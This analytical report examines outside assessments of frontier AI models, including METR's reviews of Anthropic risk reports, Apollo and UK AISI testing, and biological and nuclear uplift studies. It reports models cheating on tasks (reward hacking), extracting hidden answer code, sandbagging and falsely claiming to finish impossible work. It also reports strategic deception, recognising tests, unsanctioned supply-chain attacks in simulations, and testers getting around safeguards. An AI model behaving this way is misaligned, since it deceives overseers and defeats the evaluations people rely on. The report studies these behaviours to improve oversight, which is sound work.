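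When METR published the review, it warned that it had relied on Anthropic to answer many questions in good faith, and that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could give false answers on the checklist or leave out an unfavourable experiment, and one interview would probably not reveal either.

### Claude Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covered a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR saw a draft of the internal review and the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Its account of the process mentions no checklist or staff interviews, so in this respect the review seems to have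 involved less checking than the pilot.

However, while measuring the model's time horizon, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had used different equipment and checks for the two models, but it gave METR a reason to doubt that Anthropic's tests had found all the model's bad behaviour.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but had two major objections to the argument. Many of Anthropic's tests for misalignment used artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model could recognise them. Without a study of how this affected the model's behaviour, good results were weak evidence. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests.

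The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought better tools could make the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR noted from the system card that five had originally said this was likely or already possible but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and it worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. The zero Anthropic reported was accurate as a final count, but METR thought it overstated the evidence.

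Some of METR's judgments depended on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had used AI to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. METR downgraded a significant objection to a minor one after Anthropic privately shared more results, including that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done basic checks on those. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which reassured METR slightly about the model but made it slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. METR learned of the fault only because Anthropic disclosed it, though replication might also have found it.

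METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant and six minor objections. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as the main source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. METR had mostly agreed in its draft that Anthropic's training was unlikely to produce such goals, and it agreed fully after the revision. Its overall verdict and both major objections did not change. METR (2026) published the two versions together and expected Anthropic to update its public report to match the revised one.

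METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence is not available before a launch.

### The February 2026 report on automated research

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report claimed there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. In its next review, in May, METR agreed with this claim but said the report did not adequately support it.

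The main problem was again a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and noted from its earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that models could greatly speed up AI research before they could do all of it.

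METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated an important field. The more useful finding was that Anthropic had not shown its claim to be true, which a headline saying only that METR agreed would omit.

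METR also updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and still found the support for the conclusion inadequate. METR recommends that readers use the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it. Otherwise a developer could publish a weak argument, fix it with a reviewer's help and end up with a review that makes the first version look better than it was.

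### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that any harm from known misalignment is likely to be small. It lists as one limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR had raised this objection twice, though its reviews may not be why Anthropic listed it.

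METR published separate reviews of two sections, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called this October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes their verdict in a heading as questioning the report's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

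The November review covered automated research and was part of METR's larger study of Anthropic's pace of development. ETV Bharat reported that METR received test scores for unreleased models and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

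A model can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold exists to give the developer time to prepare. The disagreement may matter more in practice than the agreement, since thresholds in a safety framework determine when a developer must do more. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, was less tentative than the review. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes her view that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which she based on her own reading of her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's framework. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to METR's work, promised an analysis of where the company stood against that framework.

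### What reviewers still take on trust

METR's later reviews only partly addressed its warning that developers might game the process. The November review offered the best protection, because a developer that wanted to mislead METR would have had to make its internal data, private report and researchers' accounts agree with one another, which is harder than giving a false answer on a checklist. The October reviewers had less to check the report against than METR did in the pilot. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had by then announced wider access for independent evaluators.

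Publication terms improved more steadily. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole Opus 4.6 review, and METR wrote at the time that it wanted to limit such rights to redaction. By November, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers can tell when something important is missing, even if they can't judge it themselves. METR says it accepts no payment for these reviews, although developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

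A reviewer can also notice a missing assumption. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic argued that its conclusion would hold for similar models in the near future. METR replied that this depended partly on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included this condition in the pilot report but not in the new one, and METR could notice the omission because it knew the earlier argument. METR would have found it much harder to notice an experiment that Anthropic had run and never mentioned.

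METR has also begun to test safeguards directly and make its own risk assessments, so that it relies less on a developer's account. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's publications list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR can choose which dangers to examine in this kind of work, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

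## How does an assessment find problems the developer missed?

A confirmatory assessment starts from the developer's own work, so it can easily miss a danger the developer never tested for. For example, if the developer tested only how well its model helps a novice grow a virus, an assessor would need a different test to discover that the model is better at helping an expert plan experiments.

### Choosing the method

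In an open-ended assessment, the assessor decides what to test and how. The Frontier Model Forum gives two examples, METR's tasks for measuring autonomous AI research, which differ from those developers typically use, and Apollo Research's tests for scheming. Assessors may also study how a model handles ambiguous instructions or long-term plans, or look for patterns across seemingly unrelated tasks. Assessors need a model close to the one people will use, and sometimes also a version with less safety training.

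Even within one organisation, testers can have more or less freedom. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses two kinds of expert probing. In scenario-based probing, the expert checks whether a model can help with steps set out in advance, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the expert starts with a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get. Fixed scenarios make models easier to compare, but with a broad goal the expert can find a route that nobody had planned to test.

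Adversarial testers need a model with safeguards like those the developer will actually use. The Forum suggests giving them a list of known weaknesses, so they don't find the same ones again, and a clear policy on forbidden content, so they can recognise a failure. For a model with few users, testers concentrate on skilled attackers who would put in a lot of effort. A model open to everyone must also withstand unskilled people who keep trying.

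Letting outside assessors choose their own methods doesn't guarantee that the methods will be good. The Forum warns that the quality of outside methods varies and that few people are both skilled at testing models and deeply knowledgeable about a dangerous field. Outsiders who learned the subject from the same papers as the developer's staff may also miss the same problems.

Agreement between assessors who use different methods is stronger evidence than any one result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long hacking scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved 5. With five attempts at each of UK AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4%. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 points, so this test alone leaves some doubt about which model is better. CAISI also found that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT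 models on its hacking challenges, although its specialists saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they questioned the model by hand.

### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Finding a failure and showing that failures are rare require different kinds of testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a small share *p* of requests. If an assessor tries *n* requests, drawn independently at random, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When the assessor sees no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

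An assessor who sees no failures in 300 random trials can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the true rate is 0.1%, 300 random trials will miss the problem about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74), yet a service that answered a million such requests a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

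A directed search can be much faster. Suppose there are 500 equally common kinds of request, and the model fails on only one of them, where it gives a dangerous answer half the time. The overall failure rate is still 0.1%. A specialist who suspects that kind of request and tries it ten times has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one failure. But if the model fails in five of the ten attempts, the specialist still doesn't know the overall rate, because it also depends on how often people make such requests, and tests chosen on purpose don't measure that.

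If the developer's test left out a kind of request, even three million trials without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kinds it included.

The 3/*n* rule also doesn't hold when the trials aren't independent. An assessor might write 30 scenarios and reword each 100 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the 3,000 trials contain about as much information as 30, and the upper bound is roughly 10%. Trials may also differ from ordinary use in ways nobody has noticed. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the settings where assessors tested the model.

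Random sampling is better suited to accidental harms, such as a model occasionally deleting a user's files, because the developer needs to know how often they happen. For deliberate misuse, directed search works better, since a single reliable failure may be enough for an attacker, who can use it again.

### METR's measurements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR designed its time-horizon tests to measure ability, but they can also uncover bad behaviour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR has more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. The model attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in total. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

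Before it accepts the result, METR looks for runs in which the model succeeded by taking shortcuts, which researchers call reward hacking. Keyword searches, language models and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. OpenAI reported that this review lowered the estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

The correction made GPT-5.4 look less capable but also less trustworthy. A developer that relied on automatic scoring would have overestimated the model's ability, which is the safer mistake when choosing safeguards, but might not have noticed the cheating. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public page on 10 April 2026, five weeks after the date of OpenAI's system card, so the published estimate came too late to affect the release decision.

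METR (2026) had a larger version of the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted runs with cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
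|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR's own method had found an important problem with the model's behaviour, but METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

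METR believes that the wording of a task and the instructions around it can also affect how often a model cheats. Its tests show that GPT-5.6 Sol will cheat in some circumstances, but not how often it would do so for a customer.

OpenAI had not missed this kind of behaviour entirely. It shared incidents from its internal use of the model with METR, which drew on both those incidents and its own observations when it wrote that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Readers of a published assessment often can't tell whether a finding was new to the developer or only to the public. For example, UK AISI announced on 28 September 2026 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. The announcement doesn't establish whether OpenAI had already seen this behaviour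 in its own tests.

### Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-5.5

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that hid its abilities could appear to be below a capability threshold it had actually passed, and more capability tests of the same kind might not reveal this. Apollo therefore tested the model in a situation where a high score might lead the developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release, and compared the results with those from a version of the test without this threat. Lower scores under the threat would have been evidence of sandbagging.

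GPT-5.5's scores didn't fall. On two of the tests, it answered every question correctly in both conditions. On another, it scored 99.6% despite having an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo Research's assessments that did not sandbag on any task of this kind. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing abilities.

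But the model's written reasoning made the result harder to interpret. On the test with the 99.6% score, 52% of the samples with the threat contained moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with 0% of the samples without the threat. The model may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test.

GPT-5.5's low error rate favours the more reassuring explanation, but only if the model usually writes down its suspicions. If it had sandbagged whenever it did not suspect a test, it would have made many mistakes in the 48% of samples where it didn't mention suspecting one. It answered only 0.4% of all the questions incorrectly, so even if every mistake fell in that group, its error rate there was below 1%. However, if the model can suspect a test without mentioning it, it may have done so in some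 of those samples. More samples of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because they too would reveal only the suspicions the model wrote down.

Apollo also gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour.

OpenAI's own test of GPT-5.5 was closer to random sampling. It took coding sessions from inside the company, had GPT-5.5 continue them from a fixed point in a simulated environment, and used an automated monitor to classify what the model did. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, nearly always in minor ways. The monitor assigned the second-highest severity level to 0.01% of cases with either model and never assigned the highest. This test gives a better idea of how often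 the model misbehaves in ordinary work, at least among OpenAI's staff. Apollo's impossible task revealed a specific weakness much more clearly, but it can't show how often a user would encounter it.

Overall, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the earlier models Apollo had tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also prevent an assessor from reaching any judgment. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In an online post, Ivanov reports that the model's strong awareness of testing was one reason Apollo could not properly evaluate its alignment. The system card he quotes says Apollo had access to two early checkpoints, on 24 and 26 January 2026. Declining was more informative than reporting a clean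 score from tests Apollo didn't trust. UK AISI also considers awareness a key problem for alignment tests, and it worked to make its own tests more realistic when it examined whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research.

### Findings that led to changes

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, UK AISI found a way around the model's cyber safeguards that worked on every harmful query in the test. OpenAI had supplied those queries, which limited what the search could cover. In response to the finding, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify whether the final version was sufficient because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

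Other outside red teamers attacked GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI reports that their work helped it confirm that later configurations were more robust, and that the final one blocked every verified high-severity attack from these campaigns. OpenAI already knew about those attacks when it chose the final configuration, which weakens this result as evidence of robustness. UK AISI avoids a similar problem in its capability tests by using one set of tasks to improve a model's performance and a separate set to measure it. Testing a repaired safeguard properly likewise requires a new search by people who are free to try new attacks.

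The same difficulty arose in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for a user. The outside testers included UK AISI and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities testers found, which left it unclear how hard it would be to find new ones. The fixes probably made the product safer, but they also made the earlier tests a poor guide to the released version.

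Apollo assessed Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a contract with Anthropic, which wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own testing. Apollo found that an early snapshot of the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, Fortune (2025) reported. It did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but it considered the rate of deception too high for internal or public use.

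Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it applied to the smaller Sonnet 4. It wrote in the system card that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen in early snapshots. It attributed the behaviour mostly to a fault that made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text that sets up a model before a user's first message. Anthropic had not yet mitigated this fault in the snapshot Apollo tested.

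It is therefore hard to say how much Apollo's advice changed. Anthropic did not release the snapshot in the state Apollo tested, but it had already noticed the problem and might have made the same decision without Apollo. Apollo's list of assessments mentions only the early snapshot, so it provides no independent evidence that the release version was better. The fault may also have hidden subtler problems. When a model readily follows harmful instructions, testers will see a lot of deception from that cause and may miss deception that has another cause.

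Testing an early snapshot gives the developer time to retrain the model if the assessment finds a serious fault. If the fault is found in the final checkpoint, the developer has to choose between adding safeguards, delaying the launch and accepting the risk. But the earlier the test, the less its results apply to the finished model, so a developer that wants both time to retrain and an accurate picture of the finished model has to pay for a second round.

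### When a search finds nothing

A clean result means more when the search was more likely to find a problem if one existed. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness. If the search would find such a weakness 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 9%. If it would find the weakness 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. Readers of a report can't tell these two searches apart if they learn only that testers found no serious problem.

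UK AISI's cyber assessment of GPT-5.5 included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which UK AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and if given only three attempts, it would fail all of them about 73% of the time. With slightly worse luck, all ten attempts would have failed, and UK AISI would have reported that GPT-5.5 could not complete the attack.

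More computing power might also have raised the success rate, since performance was still improving at UK AISI's computing limit. OpenAI accepts that its own capability tests and those of its outside partners give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more capability.

Expert red teaming costs more than automated testing, and UK AISI usually tries each scenario only once. A model that gives dangerous help half the time would pass such a test half the time. In its first year, UK AISI described a three-tier system meant to make good use of its experts' time. Automated tests that take a few days look for signs of concern, and worrying or surprising results lead to one or two weeks of more hands-on testing. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert testing. The system's main weakness is that a dangerous model could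 get through the automated tests without raising concern and might then never face the more thorough ones. UK AISI acknowledged that it did not yet know how well the results of one tier predict those of the next.

A report that testers found no problems is much more useful if it states how many attempts they made, how much time and computing power they had, and how skilled they were. For example, NPR reported that SecureBio disclosed it had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. Readers can reasonably give less weight to SecureBio's failure to find a danger in that time than to the dangers it did find.

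Testers' access matters too. When UK AISI searched for weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without certain protections, and internal policy guidance. An ordinary attacker would have none of this. If testers with these advantages find nothing after a long search, the safeguards are probably quite strong. If they find a weakness, an outsider may take much longer to discover it, though developers would be unwise to count on that.

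Some weaknesses will appear only after release, when many more people try to misuse a model. The Frontier Model Forum warns that these may include the most dangerous ones. After launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept looking for weaknesses by offering selected researchers a bug bounty for a single attack that could defeat the model's biological safeguards across a series of challenges.

A cleaner result on misaligned behaviour can be a reason for more concern. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. If a future model showed far fewer problems, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. To tell whether that model was better behaved or just better at hiding, METR would need to know how OpenAI had trained and monitored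 it. METR says an ordinary assessment before release can't provide this information.

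## When do developers hire outsiders for expertise they lack?

AI developers hire outsiders when a test needs people or facilities they don't have. Judging a model's advice on growing a virus requires a virologist, watching a beginner follow that advice requires a laboratory, and checking answers about nuclear weapons requires someone with a security clearance. A developer may also have the right specialists, but too few of them in the weeks before a launch. In a supplementary assessment, outsiders design or run the part of the developer's own testing that it can't staff or host itself.

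The Frontier Model Forum describes this work as evaluation tailored to the developer's internal use. Outsiders most often contribute specialist knowledge, but they may also bring methods from other fields, such as safety analysis from high-risk industries. A developer that hires them when needed does not have to keep a large permanent team for every possible danger.

The assessment goes first to the developer's own safety team, which usually wants the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. The assessment can serve its purpose without being published.

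### Expert probing for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from a model "uplift". A question set can measure what a model knows, but it is weaker evidence of how much uplift a particular kind of user would get from that knowledge. OpenAI therefore asked specialists to judge the uplift.

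According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), seven experts with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the product. They tried their own scenarios from beginning to end. Some tasks required the model to take actions, such as operating biological design software or downloading genomes. Others required only information, such as a laboratory protocol or the likely cause of a failed experiment.

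The experts then filled in a survey on how well the model had done, how much it would help different users, and how it compared with other models and resources. In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI explained that the experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves against how much it would help a novice.

On average, the experts rated the model's success at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. It answered questions roughly as well as a specialist but did worse on tasks that required action, perhaps because of technical glitches. The experts thought it would be especially useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, and that it might do days of research in minutes. An undergraduate who knew some biology would still need practical skills and judgment. The model also made mistakes that could lead even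 a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful novice who kept trying.

The system card doesn't give separate scores for novices and experts, although that comparison was central to the exercise. It also doesn't show how closely the experts agreed. An average of 7.7 could mean everyone gave similar scores, or that five gave a 9 and the other two a 4 and a 5. The experts were estimating what a novice could do without watching one try, which is hard for people who learned the basic techniques long ago.

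OpenAI listed the exercise as one of seven biological evaluations of ChatGPT agent. It decided to treat the product as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, citing a small improvement over earlier models that were already close to the threshold. The card doesn't specify how much weight OpenAI gave the experts' survey, so it is unclear whether the survey changed the decision.

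Outside experts had a clearer influence on which dangers OpenAI prepared for. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, but experts who helped with its threat model (a description of who might misuse the model and how) warned that the model might also help experts create, modify and deploy known biological threats. OpenAI says it addressed this danger before launch as well. In their survey, the seven experts expected people with training to benefit most, which suggests that this was sensible.

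OpenAI also used expert probing for GPT-5, and its November post says it shared the exercise in the system cards for both launches. But the GPT-5 card doesn't list expert probing among its biological evaluations, and its biology chapter gives no number of experts or panel ratings. It does cover 19 contractors with doctorates in biology, who spent about 380 hours trying to get past the safeguards. They reported 46 possible ways around them, three of which produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. OpenAI says a monitor would have blocked those three. These contractors were testing the safeguards, so their results don't show whether a panel would have rated GPT-5 above or below ChatGPT agent's 7.7.

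### Hiring test writers, novices and graders

Experts can also write tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI wanted laboratory questions whose answers a model couldn't find online. It asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used themselves, and to change several steps of any that came from a publication. The scientists then added realistic mistakes and described the failed result. This produced 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for the model. With only twelve people, that score depends on the two or three near the top, so one unusually good recruit could change it.

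OpenAI also hired people because they lacked expertise in biology. To test ChatGPT agent, a vendor recruited contractors who had studied other science or engineering subjects. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and one with ChatGPT agent available. The quizzes had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either abrin, a plant toxin, or anthrax.

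| Quiz | Average without ChatGPT agent | Average with ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 points, ± about 9 |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 points, ± about 12 |

The margins on the differences come from the 95% intervals that OpenAI reports for each average, assuming the groups are independent. OpenAI sized the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and concluded that there wasn't one. The data support that conclusion, but they don't rule out a gain of up to about 15 points on the abrin quiz.

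The novices also used a near-final version of the product with its safeguards on, whereas the seven experts had a model that would answer anything. The study therefore can't show how much the underlying model could teach a novice. OpenAI first described the study cautiously, as an imperfect proxy that provided some additional reassurance. Later in the same card, it wrote that the study had demonstrated that novices could not gain significant uplift. It repeated this claim in the GPT-5 card without describing a new study, using a modest piece of contract work on one model to support a public safety claim about another.

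Anthropic used several contractors for a trial that measured how much Claude would help someone plan to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 people who had up to two days to write a plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined.

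With an outside grader, Anthropic's staff didn't mark their own model's work, although whoever writes a rubric still decides what counts as progress. The small groups are a bigger limitation. With ten people in each, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, more than twice the size OpenAI's study aimed to detect.

A trial's small size is less of a problem when the developer treats an unclear result as a reason for caution. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 says the company could not rule out, after this trial and its other tests, that the model gave the level of help its framework calls ASL-3. Anthropic released the model with the stricter safeguards for that level. If it had instead used the trial to argue that weaker safeguards were enough, the small groups would have been a serious problem.

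Written plans and quizzes don't show whether a person can do laboratory work by hand. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure. Some had only the internet, while others also had OpenAI's o1 model, and the researchers recorded what they did. A software company that wants this kind of evidence will usually need someone else's laboratory and staff who can keep beginners safe in it.

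### Nuclear tests in a classified setting

Governments keep much of what they know about nuclear weapons secret, so a private company can't easily tell whether a model's answer about them is dangerous. Anthropic gave this as its reason for working with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. The partnership began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.

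The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically. To test it, the company needed examples, but the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA supplied. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

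The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and was 96.2% accurate overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, while in real use nearly all conversations are harmless. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 4%. Even a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

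Anthropic's account includes these figures, which show how well the safeguard did in a test, but no finding about how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons, so readers didn't learn how great the danger was. The company did get a safeguard it couldn't have built alone, which was a good result for a supplementary assessment.

The NNSA also had its own reasons to take part. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. In the nuclear work, the government could decide what the developer was allowed to know, whereas a hired biologist normally needs the developer's permission to publish.

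### Independent assessment or contract work?

The Forum counts supplementation as a function of third-party assessment, even though it regards this work as less about evaluating safety claims. It also expects effective assessments to involve independent judgment, whatever their function. The seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent seem to have had that independence, because they chose their own scenarios and gave their own ratings. Scientists wrote laboratory questions for GPT-5, but OpenAI decided what a model's score on them meant, so the scientists' role is better described as contract work, as is the vendor's recruitment of novices.

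Ownership of the results doesn't reliably distinguish these two arrangements. Under OpenAI's published contract excerpts, a supplier's work product is OpenAI's confidential information. The excerpts come from agreements for pre-deployment assessments in general, so an assessor that brings its own methods may sign the same terms. Payment doesn't distinguish the arrangements either, though it raises a conflict of interest in both.

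A more useful question is who reached the conclusion. SecureBio also assessed ChatGPT agent, using its own tests, and OpenAI credited it with the conclusion that the product's skill at combining many sources gave it some new abilities that would help a malicious actor. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio could tell readers directly that the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed human judgment. The seven experts have no report of their own, so readers know their views only from OpenAI's two-paragraph summary of the results.

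Some work falls in between. Signature Science, which specialises in national security and the life sciences, designed its own scenarios to test whether ChatGPT agent could help invent new biological threats. Its experts judged the results against set risk thresholds, rated none as Critical, and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources. The experts made their own judgment about the risk, but OpenAI had set the question. Goodfire's 2026 work at OpenAI, which mainly serves the company's own researchers, is also hard to classify.

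There is a good case for reporting supplementary work separately from independent scrutiny. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI covers red teaming and external assessments in a single chapter, and reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on the red teaming. Readers could easily mistake this measure of the help OpenAI obtained for the amount of independent scrutiny. They can also underestimate outside help when it is listed under internal evaluations, as OpenAI did with the Gryphon Scientific questions.

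The distinction matters more when a safety claim depends on this kind of work. In September 2026, MCNAIR published an outside review of Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. According to the review, the finding depended mostly on the model's failures in red teaming by experts and non-experts. To weigh such a claim, readers need to know how many people took part, what the developer asked them to do and how far they agreed.

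Separate reporting might lead some readers to dismiss useful evidence because the developer commissioned it for its own use. That risk seems small compared with the benefit, and the reporting would take little work. Developers could state in the system card who chose the tasks, who rated the answers and who wrote the conclusion. OpenAI has published most of this for the seven experts who tested ChatGPT agent, but much less for the GPT-5 panel.

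## How do promises and laws shape what is commissioned?

A developer that commissions an assessment to learn about its model wants to know whether the model is dangerous. Once the developer has made a promise or a law applies to it, the assessor may instead have to check whether the developer kept the promise or complied with the law. The assessor can often do this from records, without running the model.

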